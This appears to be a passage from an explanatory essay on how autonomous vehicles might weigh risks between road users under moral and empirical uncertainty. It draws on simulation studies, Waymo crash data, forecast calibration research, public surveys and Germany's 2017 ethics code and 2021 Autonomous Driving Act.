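Expected choiceworthiness gives each manoeuvre an average score. Hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, instead involves checking, for each possible outcome, whether the decision-maker could still defend the choice afterwards. Suppose someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss and lose, they can say that the chance was worth taking. They would have no such defence for taking the apple, so the procedure recommends the coin.

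In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) turned hypothetical retrospection into a program. An outcome counts against an action if it violates a principle that some outcome of another action does not, and if the first action was also more likely than the other to violate that principle. The program picks the action most likely to have an outcome that does not count against it.

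They tested it on a library system that could recommend a helpful book to a student only by using other students' borrowing records. When the only aim was for the student to pass a test, the program recommended the book. After they added a rule against misusing data, recommending the book was open to criticism whatever the outcome. Withholding it was defensible in the 30 per cent of cases where the student passed anyway, so the program withheld it.

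In the street example, suppose the team considers only total harm and a rule against hitting bystanders. The left swerve has the lowest expected harm, so it is defensible whenever the car misses the motorcyclist, which happens 90 per cent of the time. Braking is defensible 70 per cent of the time and the barrier 40 per cent, so the car swerves left. The barrier comes last because a crash there is likely, even though it would be mild. The method counts how often the team would have something to regret but not how much, which is a serious weakness when the possible outcomes range from a bruise to a death.

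A later version handles sequences of decisions and ranks theories, with ties allowed, instead of giving them credences. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla. When Hal's and Carla's survival ranked equally, the planner had Hal take the insulin. When Carla's survival ranked higher, it had him leave her insulin alone. Adding an absolute ban on stealing at the same rank as the other two didn't stop the theft, but it raised the planner's measure of expected regret from 0.109 to 0.237. Computing each plan took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, though the problem was tiny compared with driving on a city street.

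A clear advantage of this approach for carmakers is that it produces reasons people can follow. After a crash, "we took the option with the lower expected harm" is easier to examine than a credence-weighted total.

### Being unsure how to hedge

Sepielli also raises the worry of a regress. A team that is unsure which moral theory is right may be equally unsure how to hedge. It could assign credences to the hedging methods and combine those methods, but it would then need a method for combining them, and so on without end.

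The methods give different answers. The table shows how high the credence in least total harm must be before each method sends the car left, with the remaining credence split between the other two theories as before.

| Method | Car swerves left above |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | 0.38 |
| Weighted median | 0.50 |
| Borda voting | 0.63 |
| Variance voting | 0.72 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, scaled 0 to 1 | 0.74 |

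A team with a credence of 0.7 would therefore choose a left swerve under three methods and the barrier under two. If the team took a vote among the methods, it would still need to justify using a vote.

A team that adopts a single rule outright faces the same regress, because it has also chosen a way of dealing with its doubts, usually without arguing for it. The regress matters only when the methods disagree. Below 0.38 none of them sends the car left, and above 0.74 all of them do. Between those values, the team has to stop the regress somewhere and give its reasons. If it rejects the method of following its favourite theory because the result depends on how it counts theories, the disputed range narrows to between 0.50 and 0.74.

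## Does the choice of rule change who is hurt?

In the street example, different rules send the car in different directions, but a car will hardly ever face that situation. If the rules lead to the same action in nearly every other situation, choosing between them will change very little, and designers might do better to spend their time on sensors and brakes.

### Rare dilemmas and routine risks

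The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that debating trolley cases could distract regulators from getting autonomous vehicles onto the road safely, because people overestimate vivid dangers and neglect ordinary crashes, which are far more likely. The article also doubts that trolley cases have taught anyone much, because commentators who reach a conclusion generally say that cars should ignore age and sex, which is common sense.

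The best-known accidents fit this view because they didn't involve a choice between two victims. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) identifies two that shook public confidence. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) reply that moral choices can arise without an unavoidable crash. Tiny shifts of risk, such as those from Goodall's car edging away from trucks, become actual injuries over billions of miles. A bull bar, the metal frame on the front of some off-road vehicles, also shifts risk. It protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian, even though nobody who fits one is choosing a victim.

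Lane position beside a cyclist shows how the risks add up. The numbers here are invented. A car is overtaking a cyclist on its right, with another car in the lane to its left. Moving 20 centimetres to the left lowers the probability of hitting the cyclist by 1 in 100 million, and raises the probability of scraping the other car by 2 in 100 million. If M is the number of miles, k the number of such encounters per mile and Δp the change in probability at each one, the change in the number of collisions is

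$$\Delta C = M \cdot k \cdot \Delta p$$

Suppose drivers overtake a cyclist in this way once every ten miles. For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, moving over would prevent an average of one collision with a cyclist every 100,000 years. But Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to figures that Waymo cites. If every car moved over, there would be 3,200 fewer collisions with cyclists each year and 6,400 more scrapes between cars.

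The rules differ on whether the car should move away from the cyclist. A planner that only minimises the number of collisions stays near the cyclist, because moving over causes twice as many collisions as it prevents. A planner that minimises total harm moves over if hitting the cyclist counts as 0.5 units of harm and a scrape counts as 0.02, because moving over then prevents 1,600 units of harm and causes 128. An occupant-first planner probably stays near the cyclist, since hitting another car is more likely to hurt its own passengers.

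Bonnefon and colleagues use the philosopher James Moor's term "implicit ethical agents" for cars whose only moral aim is to avoid crashes. Such a car cannot rank one harm against another, so it has no basis for choosing when every trajectory is likely to hurt somebody. This limitation seems to matter on uneventful drives too, because the car's lane position already shifts risk from one person to another.

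This answers the claim that moral rules matter only in dilemmas. How much they matter depends on Δp, which somebody still has to measure. The same multiplication applies to better headlights or faster brakes, which might save many more people than any change in the moral rule.

### What happened in the Munich simulations

Researchers can isolate a rule's effect by running planners with different rules through the same traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues did this in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic scenes. Some scenes reproduce recorded traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. They cover cities, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China.

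Of the three planners, the ethical one combined average risk, equality and worst harm with equal weights. The selfish one minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard one did not factor in risk.

Most of the estimated risks were close to zero under every planner, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, produced lower risks than the standard planner for people inside and outside the car. The risk to the car's occupants was similar under these two planners, but the risks to other people were considerably lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. These vulnerable users still faced higher risks than people in vehicles, because a collision hurts them more.

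Geisslinger and colleagues also added up the harm from all the crashes that occurred in the simulations. For people outside the car, the totals were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, and the clear advantage for vulnerable road users disappeared. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

The risk comparison is partly circular because the ethical planner is designed to lower the same estimates used to judge it, so we would expect it to do well. Crashes are a more independent check, and they have not yet shown that the ethical planner spares people outside the car. There were so few crashes, however, that the simulations could have been too small to detect an advantage.

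The traffic in these scenes also followed fixed paths. A real driver might brake when the car pulls out, but a simulated one keeps going and hits it. Because the other road users could not react, Geisslinger and colleagues switched off the responsibility term, so the simulations did not test the discount that decides between the pedestrian and the motorcyclist in the street example. The ethical planner differed from the selfish one in several principles at once, so even a clear difference in injuries would not have shown which principle caused it.

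### Whose risk the planner counts

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that allows a cleaner comparison, because only the risk it minimises changes. That risk is the car's own (egoistic), everyone else's (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). They measured outcomes by risk cost, a running total of estimated risk over the next few seconds.

Tolksdorf and colleagues repeated the scenarios with three assumptions about how well other people can predict the car, so the collective car's results are ranges. It took on 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk itself than the egoistic car did, and every other road user faced 8.4 to 22.3 per cent less. The combined risk of everyone involved was the same or lower with the collective car, and fell most when others could predict it well. Where the total was the same, the rule had only moved risk from other people to the car.

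This consideration for others slowed the car very little. At the T-junction, the collective car covered about 52 metres on average, within roughly 1 per cent of the egoistic car's distance. It could even drive more boldly. In one merging scene, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise waited for a larger gap behind them.

The altruistic car did worst overall, mainly because of the danger to itself. At the T-junction it covered as little as 46 metres, and on average it was slightly closer to the nearest vehicle than the egoistic car was, possibly because it spent longer waiting at the junction while traffic went past. A planner can evidently give way so much that it puts its own car in more danger. This is a practical reason not to ignore the car's own risk, whatever one thinks of self-sacrifice.

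The percentages come from a narrow set of situations. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 took place at T-junctions with the same road layout and number of vehicles, and only the starting conditions varied. Another 71 involved merging, and 65 came from recordings of a California highway. As in Munich, the other traffic could not react. The percentages also refer to estimated risk, so a 22 per cent cut may not mean 22 per cent fewer injuries.

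The two studies give reasonable evidence that a moral rule changes how a car drives and who bears the estimated risk. The evidence that it changes who gets hurt is much weaker.

### Crashes in a real fleet

The latest injury data from Waymo's fleet cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The method behind these data was peer-reviewed in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which sorted crashes into eleven types and compared the first 56.7 million miles with human driving on similar roads in the same places.

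For an independent comparison, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the reports that companies must file with the US regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. Their figures cover about 50 million Waymo miles up to the end of 2024.

| Person involved | Waymo's count of its injury crashes | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Police-reportable crashes counted by Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
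|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 1 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |

By the company's own figures, there were 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists, 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists and 82 per cent fewer overall. Teoh and colleagues found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes overall and 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes.

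The independent estimate for cyclists rests on three crashes, and its interval runs from well under half the human rate to nearly four times that rate. It therefore can't confirm or contradict the company's figure, although the two seem to disagree. The estimates for pedestrians and motorcyclists are just as uncertain, with one crash each. The company's data are the better guide to these groups because they cover more than five times as many miles, but an independent analysis of the same size would be reassuring.

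The mix of crashes changed too. Waymo's overall rates imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were involved in 13 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 20 per cent of the human drivers'. Rear-end collisions made up 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 17 per cent of the human drivers'. In most of Waymo's rear-end collisions, the other vehicle probably hit the Waymo. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was in front in 13 and behind in 2.

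### Good driving or a good rule?

That pattern could come from a moral rule that strongly protects pedestrians. A car that brakes hard for anyone near the kerb would spare pedestrians but shift some of the danger to the people in the vehicle behind. But a car whose rule gives pedestrians no special weight would produce the same pattern if it detected them earlier, since it can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. Rear-end injury crashes also fell, by 48 per cent, so the people in the vehicles behind were not worse off overall.

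The fleet data can't separate these explanations because they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. The two differ in eyesight, reaction time, attention and sobriety as well as in any moral priorities. Waymo also pools results from many software versions, so the published totals would not show the effect of an update that changed how much room the cars leave cyclists.

The data also classify each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, without recording whether that person was inside the Waymo, so they cannot show whether the cars favour their occupants. In 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged police-reportable, the car was empty and so had no occupants to favour.

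Comparing companies with different rules might help, but Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other operators publish few or no mileage figures. Even with those figures, it would be hard to separate the effects of moral rules from those of sensors, streets and software.

The data support the sceptics on one point, the importance of driving well. Human drivers would have been expected to have 201 injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and Waymo had 24, which is 177 fewer. A better rule that prevented a fifth of those 24 would prevent about five, so better driving would have prevented more than thirty times as many. Over ten billion miles at the same rate, though, that fifth would be nearly 180 injury crashes. A bad rule could also do more harm than these figures suggest, because a car that drives well but gives little weight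 to cyclists could have some of the 177 crashes that better driving would otherwise prevent.

### An experiment that would test the rule

To test properly whether the rule changes who is hurt, an operator would run one version of the software with two settings that differ only in the moral rule, such as the weight given to a cyclist's risk. It would assign cars to the settings at random each day, so that both groups drove similar streets in similar weather. It would decide in advance which injuries to compare, and record each injured person separately, along with where that person was.

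The difficulty is the number of miles. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the injury-crash rates per mile under the two settings, a standard approximation for the miles each setting needs is

$$m = \frac{7.85\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Waymo's 24 injury crashes involving vulnerable road users work out at about 0.088 per million miles. At the pace reported by Waymo (2026) in June, just over 4 million miles a week, a trial that used the entire fleet would take roughly this long:

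| Reduction in these crashes under the better setting | Total miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 5 years |
| 20% | 8 billion | 38 years |
| 8.4% | 48 billion | 230 years |

The last two rows are close to the top and bottom of the range that Tolksdorf and colleagues found for risk cost. Larger fleets would shorten the trial, but the software would probably still change many times before it ended. The same obstacle led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to seek a proof of safety instead of relying on road tests. A study quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* estimates that just showing autonomous vehicles are safe would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

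A quicker trial could measure more frequent events, such as the gap a car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist, or how often a pedestrian has to jump back. If a car overtakes a cyclist once every ten miles, the fleet would provide 400,000 measurements a week, enough to detect a difference of a few centimetres. Researchers would still need a model to estimate injuries from these measurements, and any error in the model would affect the estimate. But they could check whether the rule had changed how the cars drive on real streets, where people react to them.

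Researchers could also use reconstructed crashes to compare injuries under two moral rules. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Comparing the two rules crash by crash would remove most of the noise that makes a road trial so long, because the situations would be identical. The simulated people would have to react realistically, and neither the Munich researchers nor Tolksdorf and colleagues tried to model this.

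Some effects would appear only if a whole city used the same rule. One is how much the responsibility discount would deter pedestrians from stepping out on purpose. Pedestrians can't tell which setting an approaching car has, so if half the cars used the discount, people would respond to the mixture. To measure this effect, researchers would have to assign entire cities to one setting or the other, and include enough cities to rule out ordinary differences between them.

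## Can the car know enough to apply the rule?

A moral rule can protect people as intended only if the car's estimates are roughly right. To minimise total harm, a planner must estimate how likely each manoeuvre is to harm each person nearby, and how badly, whereas braking in lane requires little more than detecting something ahead.

### How little it takes to change the answer

In the street example, the rule of least total harm sends the car left because the estimated chance of hitting the motorcyclist is 10 per cent. If that chance is p and every other figure stays the same, the left swerve has a total risk of 0.020 + 0.8p, against 0.120 for the barrier. The two risks are equal at p = 12.5 per cent, and above that the rule sends the car right.

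The decision is nearly as sensitive to other figures. If the harm from hitting the barrier were 0.16 instead of 0.20, the car should go right. If the chance of hitting the pedestrian while braking were below about 19 per cent instead of 30 per cent, it should brake.

Mistakes close to the tipping point add little to the expected harm. If the true chance of hitting the motorcyclist is 13 per cent, swerving left adds only 0.004 compared with the barrier. But the error determines whether the motorcyclist or the occupant bears most of the danger, which matters a great deal to both. Larger mistakes also add substantially to the expected harm. At a true chance of 30 per cent, the left swerve carries more than twice the risk of the barrier.

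The estimate of how often a swerve ends in a collision has to come from models, because nobody could settle it by counting. To distinguish a rate of 12.5 per cent from one of 10 per cent, by the same statistical standard as the trial in the previous section, researchers would need about 1,200 comparable swerves, and well over a hundred of them would end in a collision.

### Wrong labels and missing crashes

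According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), deployed vehicles still fail mainly through errors in perceiving and classifying objects. A wrong label can distort a moral choice even when the car has located the object exactly. Suppose the software gives a shape in the next lane a 60 per cent chance of being a car and a 40 per cent chance of being a motorcycle, and a collision would do a harm of 0.1 to a car driver and 0.8 to a motorcyclist. The planner works with an expected harm of 0.38 if it receives both probabilities, but only 0.1 if it receives just the likelier label.

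*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compared two forecasting networks on driving data that keep these probabilities. The network that used them gave more accurate forecasts and better estimates of its own uncertainty. Both networks did much worse forecasting eight seconds ahead than three, and at eight seconds they were hardly more accurate than assuming that everyone moves at constant velocity.

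Harm models have a different weakness, because engineers fit them to incomplete records of past crashes. In a doctoral dissertation, Krügel (2024) points out that the event recorders in autonomous vehicles often don't trigger when the vehicle hits a vulnerable road user. If mild collisions with pedestrians go unrecorded, a model fitted to the remaining crashes will overestimate the harm mild collisions cause.

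The injury also depends on which parts of the vehicles meet. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and gives each pair of circles its own severity formula, so a planner can tell a front-to-side crash from a front-to-rear one. The circles extend slightly beyond the bodywork, so for any given forecast the method overstates the probability of a collision. That bias is sensible when a planner has to stay under a risk limit, but less so when it has to choose between two people. In the street example, overstating the probability of hitting the motorcyclist by just over a quarter, while estimating the barrier's correctly, would redirect the car.

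### Overconfident forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. While building their planner, Tolksdorf and colleagues found that WaleNet, a standard forecasting network trained for the CommonRoad scenes, was not calibrated. Its forecasts were often physically impossible and, particularly for the first moments, overconfident. Whenever a forecast broke an acceleration limit, they replaced it with one from a simple model in which the other vehicle keeps its speed and rate of turn while the uncertainty grows steadily. This check catches the impossible forecasts but misses plausible ones with too little uncertainty.

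Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, measured the problem for forecasts of pedestrians. The networks they tested output a two-dimensional bell curve for each future position. If the curve is right, the person will be within k standard deviations of the predicted point with probability

$$P(k) = 1 - e^{-k^2/2}$$

which gives 39 per cent for one standard deviation, 86 per cent for two and 99 per cent for three. On one set of recordings, the 99 per cent region of a well-known network contained the pedestrian only about 82 per cent of the time.

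They then retrained the networks so that the spread of the errors matched the formula, and used the forecasts to steer a simulated robot through recorded crowds. Across 16 combinations of network and location, the robot's success rate rose in ten, fell in five and stayed the same in one. In one of the better cases, collisions fell from 20 to 9 per cent of trips even though the average error in predicted positions nearly tripled. The robot stayed further from people it could not predict, and took twice as long to arrive. Calibration also got worse when Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested one of the networks on places left out of its training.

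Forecasts of vehicle motion have similar problems. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that errors fall into a low group and a high group, with 5.9 to 42.3 per cent in the high group, depending on the network and dataset. A review, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), reports that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel, complex or interactive ones. This is a problem for applying moral rules, because they disagree most in unfamiliar scenes.

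Too much uncertainty can be dangerous as well. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) describes "probability dilution", in which a forecast spreads a person's possible positions so widely that the risk at any one place drops below the planner's limit. Suppose a car's path is two metres wide and crosses a ten-metre stretch where a pedestrian is equally likely to be at any point. The chance that the pedestrian is in the path is 20 per cent. If the forecast spreads the pedestrian over forty metres, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and a car with a limit of 10 per cent drives on only because it has less information about where the pedestrian is. In the street example, a poor view of the motorcyclist could make the left swerve look safer in the same way.

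Researchers seldom score planners on the accuracy of their predicted risks, but Serfling and colleagues propose doing so. One measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted chance of a collision and o is 1 if the collision happened and 0 if it did not.

Engineers can also widen the forecasts afterwards using conformal prediction, which *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies to highway driving. They set aside some recordings, measure how far the forecasts missed, and enlarge the predicted regions until they contain, say, 90 per cent of the true positions. But *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) notes that this coverage does not directly show whether a particular forecast is reliable. If one scene in a hundred is an emergency, the regions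 could contain 90.5 per cent of positions in ordinary scenes and only 40 per cent in emergencies, and still average 90 per cent.

### One encounter, two risks

A planner may also need more than one estimate for the same encounter, because a crash may hurt one party more than the other, and one may be better able to predict what the other will do.

To estimate risk from another driver's perspective, the car has to model what that driver expects it to do. Tolksdorf and colleagues assume that other people expect, on average, the path the car has planned. They set the uncertainty around that path by hand to low, moderate or high, because models of how other road users predict what a car will do are still at an early stage.

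This may not always measure danger. A driver's failure to predict the car makes a collision more likely only by preventing the driver from reacting well. In these simulations the other vehicles followed fixed paths, so their drivers' uncertainty could not cause a crash. Some of the risk that the planner shifted was therefore closer to a risk of alarming drivers than of injuring them. Alarm is worth avoiding, but a designer who measures both on one scale should decide how much alarm counts relative to injury.

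### Why a car cannot demand zero risk

Suppose the forecast of a pedestrian's sideways position is a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre. To keep the chance that the pedestrian strays into the car's path below 1 per cent, the car must leave a gap of about 1.2 metres, and to keep it below 10⁻⁷, about 2.6 metres. No gap is wide enough to reduce the chance to zero, so a car that required zero risk would never pass anybody. Roboticists call a milder version of this the freezing robot problem. Stopping also carries risk, because another vehicle may run into the car from behind.

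Overconfidence undermines the strictest limits most. If the true standard deviation is one metre, the 1.2-metre gap carries a risk of about 12 per cent, twelve times what the planner calculated. The 2.6-metre gap carries a risk of about 0.5 per cent, more than 40,000 times the limit. A very low cap on risk relies on the part of the forecast that is hardest to check, so it may be less cautious than it looks.

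### Planning for the estimates to be wrong

One remedy is to plan on a pessimistic estimate. Engineers give each uncertain quantity a plausible range, and the planner picks the manoeuvre whose risk is lowest when everything in the range goes badly:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \max_{\theta \in \Theta} R(a, \theta)$$

Here R is total risk and Θ contains the plausible values. Suppose the chance of a collision is between 20 and 40 per cent for braking, between 5 and 20 per cent for hitting the motorcyclist, and between 50 and 70 per cent for the barrier. The highest total risks are 0.208 for braking, 0.180 for the left swerve and 0.140 for the barrier, so the car swerves right, towards the barrier. Expected harm depends only on the average estimate, so with an average of 10 per cent for the motorcyclist, uncertainty alone would not have changed the car's choice.

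A car usually has better information about itself and fixed objects than about other people, so its estimates for other people have the widest ranges. Planning for the worst case therefore steers the car away from other people and towards danger for its own occupant. Some designers would welcome that effect, but they should choose it deliberately.

Another remedy is to penalise the worst tail of outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share β of outcomes:

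$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(a) = \min_t \left\{\, t + \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(L_a - t,\ 0)\big] \right\}$$

L_a is the total harm that manoeuvre a turns out to cause, 𝔼 is the average over possible outcomes, and the best t is the level of harm at which the worst share of outcomes begins. In the worst tenth of outcomes, braking injures the pedestrian and jolts the occupant, for a total harm of 0.52. Swerving left injures the motorcyclist and the occupant, for 0.90. Swerving right into the barrier injures only the occupant, for 0.20, so the car swerves right.

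When β is 1, CVaR equals expected harm and the car goes left. As β approaches zero, only the worst outcome counts. In this example the choice changes at β = 0.5, so β is another moral weight, which sets how far the rule moves from least total harm towards maximin. The formula also divides by β, so at β = 0.1 it multiplies any error in the tail by ten, and engineers have the least data about the tail.

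A fixed default, such as Hölzer's rule of braking in lane, avoids most of these estimates. If the figures in the street example are right, the expected harm from braking is 0.056 higher than from swerving left, but braking is better if the true chance of hitting the motorcyclist is above 17 per cent.

### What people accept when the odds are unclear

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) tested whether people would accept such a default. In their first experiment, 872 online participants read about a car that could either brake in its lane and risk hitting a pedestrian, or swerve and brake and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Some participants learned that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50 per cent, and others that the car could not estimate it.

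The Society for Risk Analysis' *To Crash or Swerve?* reports that more than 85 per cent of participants preferred the car to stay in its lane, and about 70 per cent still did when the bystander's risk was unknown. Nobody chose to swerve when the risk was 20 per cent for the pedestrian and 50 per cent for the bystander. Even when both faced a 50 per cent risk, participants found staying more acceptable. Their judgments varied considerably with the probabilities when they knew both, and less when one was unknown.

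Meder and colleagues conclude that people see an emergency stop in lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise expected loss. But swerving in their study always threatened someone on the pavement, so participants may partly have wanted to protect an uninvolved person. An option like the barrier would help to separate that motive from a preference for stopping in lane.

In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car after learning what had happened. When it had stayed in its lane, a collision did not change their view of what it should have done. When it had swerved, about 40 per cent preferred swerving if it had hit no one, but fewer than 20 per cent did if it had hit someone. The car had the same information in both cases, so the bad outcome did not make the decision worse. A manufacturer that programs swerves should still expect the public to judge them by their results.

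People weigh the odds more closely when the numbers at risk are unequal. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, ran three studies with 1,011 Americans. In the standard trolley problem, 92 per cent would divert the trolley from five people to one, and 91 per cent would still do so if the five had a 1 per cent chance of escaping. Support fell gradually as that chance rose to 20, 50 and 80 per cent, reaching 49 per cent when it was 80 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of escape, each option leads to one expected death, so we would expect an even split if people were minimising expected harm.

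The third study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car passing five road workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of hitting the single worker was 1 per cent, and the chance of hitting the group was 1, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 per cent. The answers were almost identical to those for the trolley. They changed smoothly with the odds, although critics such as Nyholm and Smids had suspected that judgments under risk might differ in kind from judgments under certainty.

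In Krügel and Uhl's German study, participants used a 99-step slider to position a car between two other vehicles. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted position was about 11 steps from the middle, away from the five, when the car was empty, and about 8 steps when the participant was inside. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) found similar preferences among nearly 11,000 people in eight countries.

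Participants in the Krügel and Uhl studies could take the stated risks as correct. Meder and colleagues tested conditions closer to those a real car faces, and the default kept most of its support.

### Which rules hold up best

The table covers two kinds of error in the street example. In the first, the car uses a wrong probability of hitting the motorcyclist, but its other estimates are unchanged. In the second, it fails to detect the motorcyclist.

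| Rule | Choice on the original estimates | Probability at which the choice changes | Choice if the car misses the motorcyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | Left | 12.5% | Left |
| Lowest individual maximum risk | Left | 15% | Left |
| Equal risk | Left | 16.3% | Left |
| CVaR, worst tenth | Right | About 1% | Left |
| Hedge with credences 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Right | None above zero | Left |
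| Duty to people not involved | Brake | None | Left |
| Maximin over harm | Right | None | Right |
| Always brake in lane | Brake | None | Brake |

The duty-based rule is robust to inaccurate probabilities, provided the car knows that the motorcyclist is too close for a safe swerve. If the car perceives the lane as empty, the duty no longer applies and the car goes left, as it does under most of the other rules. Maximin over harm sends the car right even if it fails to detect the motorcyclist, because swerving left still carries a 2 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, with a harm of 0.5, while the worst harm at the barrier is 0.2. But if the software wrongly reports a 1 per cent chance that someone is crouching behind the barrier and would suffer a harm of 0.9, maximin makes the car brake, while the change barely affects the least-total-harm calculation.

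Braking in lane suffers least from wrong estimates because it uses the fewest. If the estimates are right, however, it has the highest total risk in the example. Engineers have plenty of data from routine driving to check forecasts against, so weighing small risks there is reasonable. Forecasts are least reliable in a sudden emergency, so the case for a default such as braking in lane is much stronger then.

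A car could compare risks while its forecasts were reliable and brake in lane when they were not, but it would have to detect the change. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* proposes a threshold that separates the reliable part of each predicted path from the unreliable part, which a planner could use to decide when to switch. Designers would have to test that switch as carefully as the moral rule, because an overconfident forecast might never trigger it.

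## Who may decide, and what the law already settles

Carmakers write the software, so they set most of a planner's weights, limits and defaults. That does not necessarily give them the right to make these choices. If a carmaker's engineers choose whether to endanger the pedestrian or the motorcyclist in the street example, either person can reasonably ask who gave the engineers that authority.

### Who has a claim to decide

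People who agree about what each rule would do can still disagree about who should bear the danger, so carmakers' technical knowledge doesn't by itself justify letting them choose the rule. They know what their sensors miss and how changing one weight affects everything else, and they face the lawsuits if they get it wrong. But structural engineers also know how much weight a bridge can carry, and they don't decide alone how large the public's margin of safety should be.

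Owners have a good claim to decide about their own risk. The occupant in the street example could accept the risk of hitting the barrier, but an owner who picks a selfish setting is mostly deciding about other people's risk.

The public has a stronger claim to decide because it bears the risk. But survey respondents don't have to give reasons, listen to those who would lose, or answer for the result, so their views are evidence for whoever decides rather than a decision.

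Governments have to answer for what they decide, since voters can remove them and courts can overrule them. They already make similar choices. A government that sets a speed limit of 60 mph on country roads accepts some deaths that a limit of 40 would prevent, and few people think carmakers should set the limit instead. Only a government could impose a common setting on every car, which is Gogoll and Müller's proposed solution to the prisoner's dilemma between owners.

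When a government chooses the rule, people who disagree know who made the decision and can campaign to change it, whereas a pedestrian has no comparable way to change a weight in a company's cost function. Governments may still choose badly or choose what the industry wants, so a legitimate decision can be wrong.

Some would say that carmakers should try different rules before anyone imposes one. That would produce useful evidence only if the carmakers disclosed their rules and published comparable injury data, and probably only a government could make them all do so.

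### Germany's limits on weighing lives

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty non-binding rules for automated driving. Under these rules, human life comes before property and animals. In an unavoidable accident, the software may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and it may not offset one victim against another.

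The commission nevertheless thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justified. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on setting victims off against one another, because a planner that reduces expected injuries will sometimes do so by moving danger from several people to one. The commission's position makes most sense if timing matters, because a rule that designers adopt in advance can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will need its protection.

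The code also forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who don't. This rule protects someone sitting in a roadside café, but it is less clear whether it protects the motorcyclist. Hübner and White's two accounts of who is uninvolved also differ on the motorcyclist.

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 made part of the code binding. A car's accident-avoidance system must avoid and reduce harm, and put human life first when it cannot protect everything. If every option endangers a life, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The Act has no equivalent of the code's protection for uninvolved people, so a planner that minimises total harm and ignores age and gender could apparently comply even if it swerved towards the motorcyclist.

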